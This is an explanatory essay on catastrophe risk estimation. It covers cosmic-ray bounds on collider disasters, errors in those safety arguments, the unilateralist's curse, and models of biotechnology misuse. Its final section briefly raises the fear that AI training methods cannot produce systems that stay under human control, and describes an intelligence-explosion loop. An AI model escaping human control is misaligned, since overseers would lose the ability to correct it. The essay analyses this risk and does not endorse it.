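Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this argument against vacuum decay in 1983. They estimated that about 10^47 collisions between heavy nuclei, at energies like RHIC's, had occurred in the region of space and time from which a bubble could already have reached us. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions by that number gives an upper bound of 2 in 10^36 on the chance that RHIC triggers vacuum decay. Most of the natural collisions involve iron, and counting only nuclei as heavy as gold raises the bound to 2 in 10^26.

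To bound the risk from strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues used cosmic-ray collisions with the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it. This comparison is less direct because RHIC fires two beams at each other, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest. One made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would tend to move at high speed and would probably break up before it stopped. Allowing for this weakens each bound about a millionfold. The result also depends on which natural collisions are a fair substitute for gold hitting gold.

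| Collisions treated as equivalent to RHIC's | Number on the Moon in 5 billion years | Bound on a catastrophe in ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at a lower energy | 10^28 | 2 in 100 billion |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, at a lower energy | 10^23 | 2 in a million |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^22 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^17 | none |

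These bounds match the corrected 2015 text of Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003); the journal version doubled the weakest bound by mistake. They are a little optimistic, because each takes r to be exactly 1/N, and at that value the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. By the rule of three, the bounds at 95% confidence are three times as large.

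The first version of the safety review had bounds ten times weaker than these, and it called a bound of about 1 in 10,000 "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers removed the phrase after Kent protested. Kent plausibly suggests that they may have mistaken strong evidence against near-certain disaster for strong evidence of safety. On their most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made some 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be exp(−10,000), which is practically zero. But if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would be one, and its survival would be no surprise.

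### Five hundred million years of safe running

Dar and colleagues wanted a bound that would hold even if every strangelet made on the Moon broke up. They looked at cosmic rays that meet nearly head-on in space with nearly equal energies, since these collisions, like RHIC's, could leave a strangelet moving slowly. Such strangelets would drift with the surrounding gas until a new star swept them up, and then they would convert the star and blow it apart. The calculation runs as follows:

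- Over 10 billion years, the gas that makes up one star would collect about 10^16 × r strangelets.
- A typical galaxy has about 2.5 × 10^10 stars. Spread over 10 billion years, that makes 2.5 × 10^16 × r exploding stars a year.
- Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per thousand years in such a galaxy. Dar and colleagues argue that strangelets can't account for more than half of that limit, or 0.0025 a year.
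- So r is below 10^-19.

RHIC's planned 2 × 10^10 collisions a year then carry a risk of at most 2 in a billion a year, or 2 in 100 million over ten years. The bound stays the same even if strangelets take up to 10 billion years to consume a star, because if the risk were higher, converted stars would outshine normal ones. The ten-year bound rises to 2 in a million only in Dar and colleagues' most pessimistic case, in which strangelets take about a hundred times as long to consume a star as to consume the Earth.

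From this, Dar and colleagues concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent pointed out that this doesn't follow. Suppose that the risk is exactly at the bound. Then the expected number of catastrophes in 500 million years is

500,000,000 × 2 / 1,000,000,000 = 1

and the chance of at least one is 63%. Dar and colleagues had found the average waiting time for the end of the world and called it a safe period. To keep the cumulative probability at the bound below 1 in a million, RHIC would have to stop after 500 years. The review made a similar slip in its first version when it described the same result as 100 million times better than safety required. A risk 100 million times higher would be 20% a year, with one catastrophe expected every five years.

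The mistake made no difference to a ten-year experiment, but it shows that specialists who could handle quark physics and galactic magnetic fields could still get the simplest step wrong, which was converting a yearly risk to a total.

### A bound is not an estimate

The figure of 2 in 100 million is an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of how many such experiments would destroy the Earth. Given the assumptions of the calculation, a larger risk would conflict with the number of supernovae that astronomers see. Better telescopes or longer records could lower the bound a thousandfold without making RHIC any safer. The true risk could be anything below the bound, and Kent stresses that it is exactly zero if current theory is right.

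Kent multiplied the upper bound on the risk, 2 in 100 million, by a world population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. Álvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel on the question, called it "absurd" to multiply such a bound by the population. But Kent was asking whether the bound alone should reassure anyone. For that purpose, it is reasonable to assume that the risk is as high as the bound allows, even though the result is not a forecast of deaths.

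Kent (2000), playing devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, explains that the bounds also depend on assumptions. If only collisions between two gold-like nuclei can make dangerous strangelets, the Moon provides no bound. The supernova bound fails if strangelets last longer than a millionth of a second but less than about a million years. Those made at RHIC would then have time to do damage, but those made in space would decay before a star collected them. The bound also fails if strangelets turn harmless after absorbing hydrogen, the element they would mostly meet in space.

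Jaffe and colleagues accepted in their revised review that suitable assumptions could invalidate the bounds, but they didn't think this mattered much. Their case rested mainly on theory, and a loophole in the astronomical evidence doesn't make strangelets more likely to exist. Kent agrees that the loopholes don't affect the theoretical arguments. But the astronomical evidence was appealing mainly because it seemed to remove the need to trust theory, which it can't do.

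### What survivors can learn from surviving

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival for more than 4 billion years under the same cosmic rays should not count as evidence that collider experiments are safe. If 999 of every 1,000 inhabited planets in a dangerous universe had already been destroyed, the people on the remaining planet would still find no catastrophe in its past, just as they would in a safe universe. Everyone who can examine their own planet's history lives on one that survived, so they can't use that history to tell which universe they are in.

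Tegmark and Bostrom address this by looking at objects whose destruction would have left observers alive. The other planets of the solar system have existed for 4.6 billion years, and their gravitational pull on one another shows that none has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter. Many stars are more than 10 billion years old. Distant objects are better evidence than nearby ones such as the Moon, whose explosion might have killed everyone who could have recorded it.

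Nobody could see a region that vacuum decay had destroyed, because the bubble spreads at the speed of light and gives no warning. Observers can exist only where no bubble has arrived, so Hut and Rees's 10^47 safe collisions are biased evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom instead use the date at which the Earth formed. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would last long enough to produce late planets, and most observers would live on early ones. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using a model of when habitable planets form, Tegmark and Bostrom conclude with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike any given place less than about once in a billion years.

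They then use the estimate in Jaffe and colleagues' review that natural collisions would trigger a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. This gives an upper bound of 1 in a trillion a year on the risk from accelerators.

Kent, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, finds two faults in this argument. The first is that the formation date is informative only if the catastrophe can strike a region before its planets exist. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that hasn't formed yet, and a passing strangelet would probably be gone before one formed. This objection is correct, but it has less force against the extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, which uses the date only for dangers, such as vacuum decay, that the ages of planets and stars can't rule out. The second fault, which is harder to repair, is that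 the factor of 1,000 is only 10 on the most cautious assumptions in the review. That would raise the bound to 1 in 10 billion a year.

### Black holes at the LHC

The argument that colliders won't create dangerous black holes has changed more than the other safety arguments. In 1999 Jaffe and colleagues wrote that no accelerator in the foreseeable future would come close to making a black hole. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was then building near Geneva, might produce them under certain assumptions about physics. Johnson (2017) traces the later changes in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. A CERN group reported in 2003 that any black hole would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process that theory predicts but no experiment has confirmed. In 2004 a pioneer of that theory questioned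 it, and CERN commissioned a new analysis that didn't depend on Hawking radiation.

Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published the result in 2008. As Ord and colleagues summarize it, their case has three layers, and each layer matters only if the one before it fails:

1. Several different theories predict that small black holes would decay rapidly.
2. If they didn't decay, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made charged black holes too, so those from a collider could be uniquely dangerous only if black holes lose their charge quickly.
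3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. When extra dimensions of space are smaller than about 20 billionths of a metre, a black hole would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it. When they are larger, it could eat the Earth quickly, but it would also eat white dwarfs and neutron stars, and cosmic rays would have seeded those stars with black holes long ago.

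Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga disputed this, and they answered some but not all of Plaga's points.

Like the barriers inside a laboratory, these layers are most useful if they fail independently. Kent warns in the 2003 article that the theoretical and astronomical arguments about strangelets aren't fully independent, because if the theory is wrong, our interpretation of the astronomical evidence could be wrong too. The same caution applies to these layers.

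Johnson sees the sequence of confident conclusions, surprises and new arguments as possible evidence that CERN wanted a particular answer. All five members of CERN's 2008 safety group worked in its own theory division. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on one of the reports, told *Physics World* in 2010 that the reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion", because the same cosmic-ray argument applied to each new speculation. His reason was scientific, but the remark does little to build confidence in the reviews. This history does not show that the LHC is dangerous, but the 1999 assurance failed when theorists applied new ideas to a more powerful machine.

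### One law, many collisions

Ord and colleagues give a formula for what a safety argument is worth once its readers allow for mistakes in it. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the upright bar means "given". Suppose that a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. That figure is only P(X | A). If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the second term alone comes to 1 in a million. The true risk is then about a thousand times the reported one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

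The total risk over a thousand runs depends on what the runs have in common. Every row of the table uses a risk of 1 in a million for the first run, and the table omits the report's own figure of 1 in a billion.

| What the thousand runs share | Cumulative probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One safety argument, and if the danger is real the first run triggers it | 1 in a million |
| One safety argument, and if it is flawed each run has its own 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster | 0.063% |
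| Nothing, because each run needs its own independent safety argument | 0.1% |

The middle row shows that repetition can matter. Even if the laws of physics are fixed, the outcome of each collision may be left to chance, because quantum processes are random. The chance of disaster per collision, r, is unknown. If r were well above 1 in 200 billion, RHIC's first ten years would almost certainly have triggered the disaster, and further runs would add nothing to E. If r were far below that, each further decade would add the same tiny amount of risk as the first.

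Nobody knows what r would be if the danger were real, so the two cases have to be averaged. Suppose r could be anywhere from 1 in 10^40 to 1, with every power of ten equally likely. If the danger exists, RHIC's planned decade would then have a 29% chance of triggering the disaster, and a thousand such decades would have a 36% chance. A thousandfold increase in collisions therefore raises the risk by only a quarter. The range is invented, but any range this wide gives a similar result, because most possible values of r are either large enough for the first run to be fatal or too small for a thousand runs to matter.

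A new type of experiment needs its own risk assessment. Jaffe and colleagues accept that physicists should reconsider black holes and vacuum decay each time a machine reaches a new energy, and the strangelet calculation shows why. The LHC also collides heavy nuclei, at about thirty times RHIC's beam energy. Cosmic rays of that energy are much rarer, so fewer natural collisions are available for comparison. Dar and colleagues found that their safety margin shrank by a factor of 53,000. Applying that factor to RHIC's bound gives about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is too high to be reassuring. Dar and colleagues didn't claim otherwise. They recommended a better argument for the LHC and noted that counting collisions between iron nuclei as equivalent to those between heavier nuclei would improve the margin by about 11 orders of magnitude.

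For colliders, then, the risk should be added up per separate safety argument, not per laboratory-year. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, warns that a disaster may eventually happen as governments run more and more large experiments. That is right for experiments that differ from one another. On Ord and colleagues' illustrative numbers, ten new kinds of collider would have a combined risk of 1 in 100,000, and a thousand would have a combined risk of 0.1%. These totals assume that the safety arguments fail independently. Most of the arguments rely on cosmic rays, so they could share a flaw, in which case the total would be lower.

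### What the numbers are worth

Some evidence supports the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. The rate may be lower in physics, but Dar and colleagues' paper takes about 30 steps to reach its conclusion, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to 0.3%. Careful review can also miss errors. Johnson (in the 2017 chapter) describes how an LHC magnet unit exploded during a test in 2007 because its designers and four engineering reviews had all missed a simple balance of forces.

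The other 1 in 1,000, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, is little more than a guess, as Ord and colleagues admit. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean that the experiment is dangerous. The collider debate has exposed at least three errors or gaps: the 500 million years, the neglect of survivor bias and the 1999 assurance about black holes. None of them revealed a real threat, which is mildly comforting, but three harmless mistakes are too few to show that less than one in a thousand is harmful. Some mistakes in physics have been deadly. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

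Physicists have tended to reject the whole exercise. Jaffe and colleagues say that no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor assumptions about physics. Dar and colleagues give an example of such an assumption. Their supernova argument would fail if strangelets stopped growing at just under the mass of the Earth, but this would require tuning the underlying theory to about one part in 10^49. In an older case, Arthur Compton reportedly put the risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere at slightly under three in a million. When Kent asked Hans Bethe about this in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that the wartime analysis had been definitive and didn't support any statement about probabilities, and he suggested that Compton had made the number up.

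Bethe's complaint also applies to Ord and colleagues' example. Suppose someone thinks the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is 1 in a million, instead of 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then about 2 in a billion, and half of that is the report's own figure. No experiment can show which estimate is right, but a physicist who considers all four conditions for a strangelet catastrophe very unlikely has good reason to choose the smaller one.

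But the formula supports a more modest conclusion that doesn't depend on the guess. When a report gives a risk far smaller than the chance that its authors made a mistake, its figure can't be the final answer. Ord and colleagues apply this to their own method. Even if there were a 90% chance that it was wrong and the report's 1 in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% would raise the overall estimate to about 1 in 10 million. They also reject the objection that such reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil. No known mechanism connects a pencil with the end of the world, so dropping it is no more likely to cause a catastrophe than holding on to it. Colliders differ because physicists have described specific ways they could cause a catastrophe, however improbable.

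### RHIC, the LHC and their successors

RHIC made its last collisions in February 2026, after about 25 years, and Brookhaven plans to use its tunnel for a machine that collides electrons with nuclei. Johnson complained in 2016 that Brookhaven had upgraded RHIC and extended its programme without a new safety assessment. If an upgrade only adds collisions, the old bound on the risk rises in proportion and the rest of the safety argument still holds. If it changes the energy or the particles, somebody has to check whether the argument still applies.

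The LHC has run at close to its full design energy since 2015. CERN scheduled it to stop in mid-2026 for about four years of rebuilding, after which it should produce roughly ten times as many collisions in total. The extra collisions add little risk because they repeat earlier ones at almost the same energy.

CERN's proposed successor to the LHC, the Future Circular Collider, still awaits approval. It would start with electrons and could collide protons in the second half of the century, at up to about 100 trillion electronvolts, roughly seven times the LHC's energy. Hut and Rees's count covers natural proton collisions a million times more energetic than those, so the argument against vacuum decay would still apply, with the same reservation about survivors. Physicists would have to rework the case against dangerous black holes for the new machine, because it depends on how fast they would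 form and grow.

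## Why does it matter who joins in, as well as how many?

Only a few institutions can afford a large collider, but methods in biology tend to get cheaper and spread, and the laboratories that adopt a method later may be less careful than those that invented it. The formula for E allows for unequal risks, but using it requires knowing the risk at every laboratory, including those nobody has studied.

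### One bad laboratory in a hundred

Suppose that 99 laboratories each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of an escape per year, and the hundredth has a chance of 1 in 100. The expected number of escapes per year is

99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 = 0.01099

and the one bad laboratory accounts for 0.01 of it, or 91%. The average risk is about 1 in 9,000, close to the running example, although no laboratory in the group has a risk anywhere near that figure.

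| Change | Chance of at least one escape in fifty years |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| The 99 good laboratories halve their risk | 41% |
| The bad laboratory matches the others | 4.9% |

The bad laboratory is hard to find. An inspector who visits ten of the hundred at random has a 90% chance of missing it, and would then estimate the total fifty-year risk at 4.9% instead of 42%. The bad laboratory may not show up in the accident record either, because it has a 61% chance of going fifty years without an escape.

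The average for well-run laboratories is therefore a poor guide to the risk as a technique spreads. If each laboratory that adopts it has a 1% chance of being as bad as the hundredth, the first ten have a 10% chance of including at least one such laboratory. A hundred have a 63% chance, and five hundred have a 99% chance. Even if Fouchier was right about the laboratory in Rotterdam, his result wouldn't apply to a laboratory that repeated the experiment without the airtight cabinets.

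### The most optimistic actor decides

Careful people with good intentions can also cause trouble when any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a project that would affect everyone and that any of several actors could carry out. Each actor judges separately whether the project would do more good than harm. A harmful project goes ahead if one actor wrongly judges it to be good, even if most of the others judge correctly. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, did so, thinking a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

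In the model, each actor's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error. The errors are equally likely to be too high or too low, and their typical size (one standard deviation) serves as the unit of value. If the true value is −1, an actor approves the project only after overestimating it by more than one unit, which happens with probability 16%. For five independent actors, the chance that at least one approves is

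1 − 0.84^5 = 58%

and for twenty it is 1 − 0.84^20, or 97%. This is the formula for E again, with errors of judgement in place of accidents. Nobody in the model is selfish or reckless, and the actors' estimates are right on average.

The size of the effect depends on how harmful the project is relative to how much the actors disagree. If the project is twice as harmful, the chance that at least one of twenty actors approves it falls from 97% to 37%. If the actors' estimates are twice as scattered, the chance that at least one of five approves the original project rises from 58% to 84%. The estimates for Rotterdam showed enormous disagreement about flu research, so in that field the curse could apply even to a very bad project.

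The curse also affects which laboratories do the work. Those that go ahead with a disputed experiment are more likely than others to have underestimated its danger, so they probably take fewer precautions against it. The average risk across all the laboratories that could do the experiment may therefore be too low an estimate for those that do it.

### Sharing information and deferring to others

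The 97% figure is based on the assumption that the twenty actors make independent errors. Real actors read the same papers and often make the same mistakes. The table shows the chance that at least one of them approves the harmful project.

| Actors | Independent errors | Half the variance of the errors is shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
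| 20 | 97% | 65% | 16% |

The last column stays at 16% because copying an error doesn't correct it. Actors do much better if they make independent estimates and then combine them. Five actors who average their independent estimates wrongly favour the project only 1.3% of the time, and five who take a majority vote do so about 3% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors become less willing to act alone until the bias disappears. They suggest discussing the evidence first, but concede that discussion may not settle the matter and can be dangerous when the information is itself the hazard. Actors who can't communicate can raise their own standards instead. In a version of the model where good and bad projects are equally common, four actors do best if each goes ahead only when its estimate of the project's value exceeds one unit. That cuts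 the chance that they approve the harmful project from 50% to 9%, but a project with a true value of +0.5 would go ahead 77% of the time instead of 99%.

The remaining option is to keep one's opinion but let somebody else decide. In the model, even a rule that the tallest actor decides removes the bias. More realistically, actors could hold a vote or follow an existing law. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended work on recombinant DNA until scientists could agree on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar, in California. But national laws can leave the problem in place between countries, since the most permissive country may then decide for all. It is also unclear who should vote, because a vote among those able to do the work leaves out anyone who thought it too dangerous to learn.

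The same model predicts the opposite bias when any one actor can block a project. A single veto can stop a project that nearly everyone rightly considers good, so giving every laboratory or government a veto would replace a bias toward going ahead with a bias toward holding back.

### Is the curse really a curse?

Bostrom and colleagues raise the main historical objection themselves. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored the majority, and Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to colleagues with the same security clearance. They reply that other pressures may have made people too conformist, in which case the curse would have partly offset that conformity.

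*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, takes that reply as a reason to reject the principle. It argues that loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things still hold people back, and it favors arguments about specific harms over a general rule of deference. A reader's comment adds that a majority may be weaker evidence than it looks if most of its members got their opinion from one person. These are good reasons not to apply the principle to all of science, but they are much weaker for an experiment that could start a pandemic, because a long run of beneficial dissenters can't make up for a terminal mistake. The essay makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, although it says well-meaning individuals are at most a minor factor there.

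A more practical criticism is that institutions already control the curse in many fields. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but gives the example of a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The chemist should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch dangerous drugs. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where there is no later check like this, as with new technologies, poorly regulated areas and small chances of extreme harm. His example of the last is flu research, where researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, and nobody had designed those checks for such a risk.

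### When thousands of people could do it

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applies the compounding argument to a whole civilization. The model assumes that n people, groups or states each control some means of ending technical civilization, and that each has the same probability p of triggering it in any year. They act independently, and the first trigger always succeeds. The chance that civilization survives for y years is then

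(1 − p)^(ny)

which is 1 − E in the notation used so far (Sotos uses E for the number of entities). The median survival time is about 0.7/(np).

To see how large n might become, Sotos counted the author names on papers about genetic techniques in PubMed, an index of medical literature. Papers from 2008 to 2015 listed about 1.56 million names, about 180,000 of which appeared on five or more papers. Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms today, but uses the count to show how many could exploit a dangerous technique if someone discovered one.

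| Entities | Yearly risk from each | Median survival | Time to a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the American and Russian leaders, with nuclear weapons) | 0.035% | 1,000 years | 14 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 690 years | 10 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in 10 million | 39 years | 7 months |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 690 years | 10 years |

The third row applies the second row's risk to people who have written five or more papers. The last row comes from a scenario in which hospitals worldwide employ a million people to write custom viruses for cancer patients. If those viruses could spread easily, each employee's yearly risk would have to stay below 1 in a billion to keep the total risk below 1% for ten years. Sotos calls that "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature".

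These results assume that n stays constant. If n grows by 2% a year, a median survival time of 690 years falls to about 135. With a fixed n, only one civilization in 10^24 would outlast 80 median lifetimes, and Sotos offers this as a possible reason why astronomers have found no other civilizations.

Shovelain and Turchin (2018) object to treating the number of actors as fixed, because technology gets cheaper. In their unfinished draft, *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, they estimate from the distribution of wealth that halving a price triples the number of people who can afford it. They assume the number of capable actors doubles every two years and conclude that nearly all the danger falls within one "dangerous decade", which could start in the 2020s.

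The draft's figures contain mistakes. The growth rate in its formula doubles the number of actors every 1.4 years, not every two. Its graph also multiplies the latest number of actors by the number of years elapsed, as if all of them had been there from the start. With one actor at the start and a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 from each, the graph gives a 99% chance of catastrophe after 20 years. Counting each actor only for the years it was present gives 36% at the same growth rate.

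The main conclusion still holds after these corrections. If the number of actors grows exponentially and each has the same small risk, E takes just under six doublings to rise from 5% to 95%, whatever the risk per actor. That is about twelve years if the number doubles every two years, or about sixty if it grows 7% a year. Making every actor ten times safer delays the rise by 3.3 doublings but doesn't slow it down. So the "dangerous decade" depends almost entirely on the two-year doubling time, which the draft takes from computer chips. Nobody has shown that the number of people able to cause a global catastrophe grows that fast, and no exponential growth can continue for long in a finite population.

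Smaller disasters might also interrupt the growth. In a draft they stopped working on in 2018, Shovelain and Turchin suggest that one of them could halt technological progress before larger disasters become possible. Disasters also limit later ones in an older model by Cooper, which Sotos generalizes. The model starts with 10 billion people, each with a 1 in 10 million chance per year of releasing a disease that kills about half the population. That means a thousand attacks in the first year, yet humanity lasts 8,000 years on average, because each attack also kills about half the potential attackers. This is not very reassuring, because population growth and attacks would balance at only a few hundred thousand people.

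### Accident and intent

Sotos's p combines accidents with deliberate attacks, but the two don't compound the same way. An accident can happen to anyone who does the work, and the risk increases with the hours worked, so laboratory-years are a sensible unit for measuring it. Training or better equipment can reduce this risk.

An attack depends on motive, which varies greatly from person to person. In the 10,000-person case, suppose that 1 person in 10 million would use the technology soon after getting access to it and everyone else never would. The chance that the group includes such a person is then 0.1%. If the group's membership never changes, the chance stays at about 0.1%. If 500 new people join each year, it reaches 0.6% after a century. Sotos's assumption of a constant yearly risk gives 9.5% for the same period. People do change, so the real risk may lie between the last two figures,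 but for deliberate misuse, the number of people who ever get access may matter more than how long they have it.

No one has measured p for either kind of event. By the rule of three, it would take 3 billion person-years without a catastrophe to show from experience that p is below 1 in a billion. In *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, Swiss life scientists pointed out that although the tools had been available for years, there had been only one large-scale misuse of research, the anthrax letters of 2001. Most of them rated the risk very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, biosecurity professionals told Olvera that biological attacks are rare because the weapons are difficult to make and not very useful. This evidence is about past attempts with past tools, and it can't rule out a small p among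 a much larger group.

Sotos also claims that letting p vary around its average can only shorten survival, so the article's results are a best case. This is true of known differences between people. In the extreme case, one person is certain to act, which makes everyone else irrelevant. But the claim is wrong for uncertainty about a rate that everyone shares. If the risk per person is equally likely to be zero or 1 in 5 million, the average is still 1 in 10 million, but 10,000 people then have a 62.5% chance of getting through 690 years instead of 50%.

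### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Sotos counts a state and a lone biologist as equally capable. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, ask whether the greater danger comes from the many actors with few resources or the few with large resources. They treat an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. More powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step, but they are much rarer.

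An invented example shows why the number of steps matters. Ten strong actors each have a 90% chance of success at each step, 100,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance, and every actor tries once.

| Steps | Expected successes, strong actors | Expected successes, weak actors | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 4 | 6.6 | 10 | 60% |
| 5 | 5.9 | 1 | 14% |
| 8 | 4.3 | 0.001 | 0.02% |

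The model in *Who Should We Fear More* has a continuous range of actors but behaves in the same way. If an attack happens, a powerful actor is more likely to be responsible, but weak actors quickly become more likely when few steps are needed. When some steps are harder than others, the hardest one is the main limit. A technology that removes a step can therefore matter far more than one that adds a few thousand users. The result also depends on who is willing to try. If weak actors were a hundred times more willing than strong ones, they would account for 94% of successful attacks that need five steps, but still only 2% of those that need eight.

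Montague (2023) goes further in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, arguing that one step is so hard that only a well-funded programme designed to do harm could produce a global biological catastrophe. On this view, governments should look for such programmes instead of restricting access for many biologists. Montague presents the argument as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, but their model already assigns more of the risk to strong actors when the chain of steps is long or one step is very hard. The argument is also about engineered organisms that are new to the people they infect, so it doesn't rule out an accidental pandemic with a known virus, as may have happened in 1977.

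Nelson has since argued, in an article with Rebecca Hersman, that the attention paid to lone attackers leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined" (quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*). GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reports much disagreement among experts, especially about lone attackers.

### Does a larger pool prove a larger risk?

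Toby Ord, a co-author of the paper on flawed safety arguments, has put the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 by 2100. Part of the reasoning is that cheaper biotechnology makes the pool of possible attackers "thousands or millions of times larger", and so more likely to include someone who wants to kill everyone. The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023) that a larger pool doesn't show that anyone in it would be able to cause such a catastrophe.

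Ord's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with several thousand members, some of them trained in chemistry and biology. It killed people with nerve gas and tried and failed to make an anthrax weapon. Thorstad denies that the cult wanted to destroy humanity, and argues that in any case its motives can't show that biotechnology will soon provide the means. He also cites *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a study by Jefferson and colleagues that treats the danger from do-it-yourself biologists as one of several myths. A reader's comment on Thorstad's essay replies that the 1 in 30 estimate covers the period to 2100, and that amateur biology in 2085 could be far more dangerous than it is now. That is possible, but the estimate still lacks evidence.

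The expected number of catastrophes is the number of people with access, multiplied by the fraction who would try to cause one and by their chance of success. In these terms, Thorstad's objection is that a pool a thousand times larger raises the total a thousandfold only if the other two factors stay the same, and newcomers to a technique are likely to be less skilled than its pioneers.

It is also unknown whether a small group could ever end civilization with biology, and this uncertainty applies to all small groups together. However many there are, the total risk from them can't exceed the probability that a small group could do it at all. Sotos's formula leaves out this limit because it assumes that every entity has a means that works.

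### Defences spread too

Biotechnology also produces defences such as vaccines, tests and treatments. Sotos accounts for these by counting only people who could defeat them, so a good defence reduces n. A partial defence would reduce p instead, which could offset growth in the number of capable people.

Sotos gives several reasons to expect defences to lag. Each new attack may need its own defence, so a civilization could remain exposed through a long series of threats even if it eventually counters every one. Besides inventing a remedy, people have to detect the outbreak, identify the cause, and test, manufacture and distribute the remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease takes hold. Governments also have to decide in time to use it. And an attack might not need to kill most people if it disrupted the systems that supply a crowded world.

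These are reasons for concern about speed, but they don't prove that defence must lose. Thorstad points out that restrictions in Wuhan and the surrounding province may have cut COVID-19 cases by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020, before any vaccine existed. Some defences, such as better ventilation, work against many airborne diseases, which weakens the assumption that each attack needs its own defence. Sotos recommends developing a defence at the same time as any therapy that someone could turn into a weapon.

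## Does the argument apply to self-improving AI?

The compounding argument applies only partly to self-improving AI. Some dangers, such as a badly configured test or a stolen model, can arise separately at each developer, so their risks add up over developers and years, as the risk of escapes does over pathogen laboratories. The greater fear is that the training methods all the developers use can't produce AI that stays under human control. Because all developers would share that flaw, each extra developer adds less to this danger, much as each extra run adds less at a collider. Adding up the risks is also harder for AI because thousands of copies of one system can fail together and competition can make every developer less careful.

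### From Good's machine to automated research

In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Salvaggio (2026) quotes the passage in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* and calls today's version of the idea speculative too.

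In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe in detail a loop in which better AI systems do more of the research, which amounts to hiring more researchers, and this larger workforce then builds better systems. The paper's 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Software improvements matter most in the near term because a developer can use an improved system almost at once, while new chips take years.

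Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce equivalent to 20 million human researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million with their margin of error. This assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than today's.

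Whether the loop speeds up depends on a race between more labour and harder problems. Let A stand for the quality of AI software and L for the research labour that goes into it. Chan and colleagues assume that

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × L^λ

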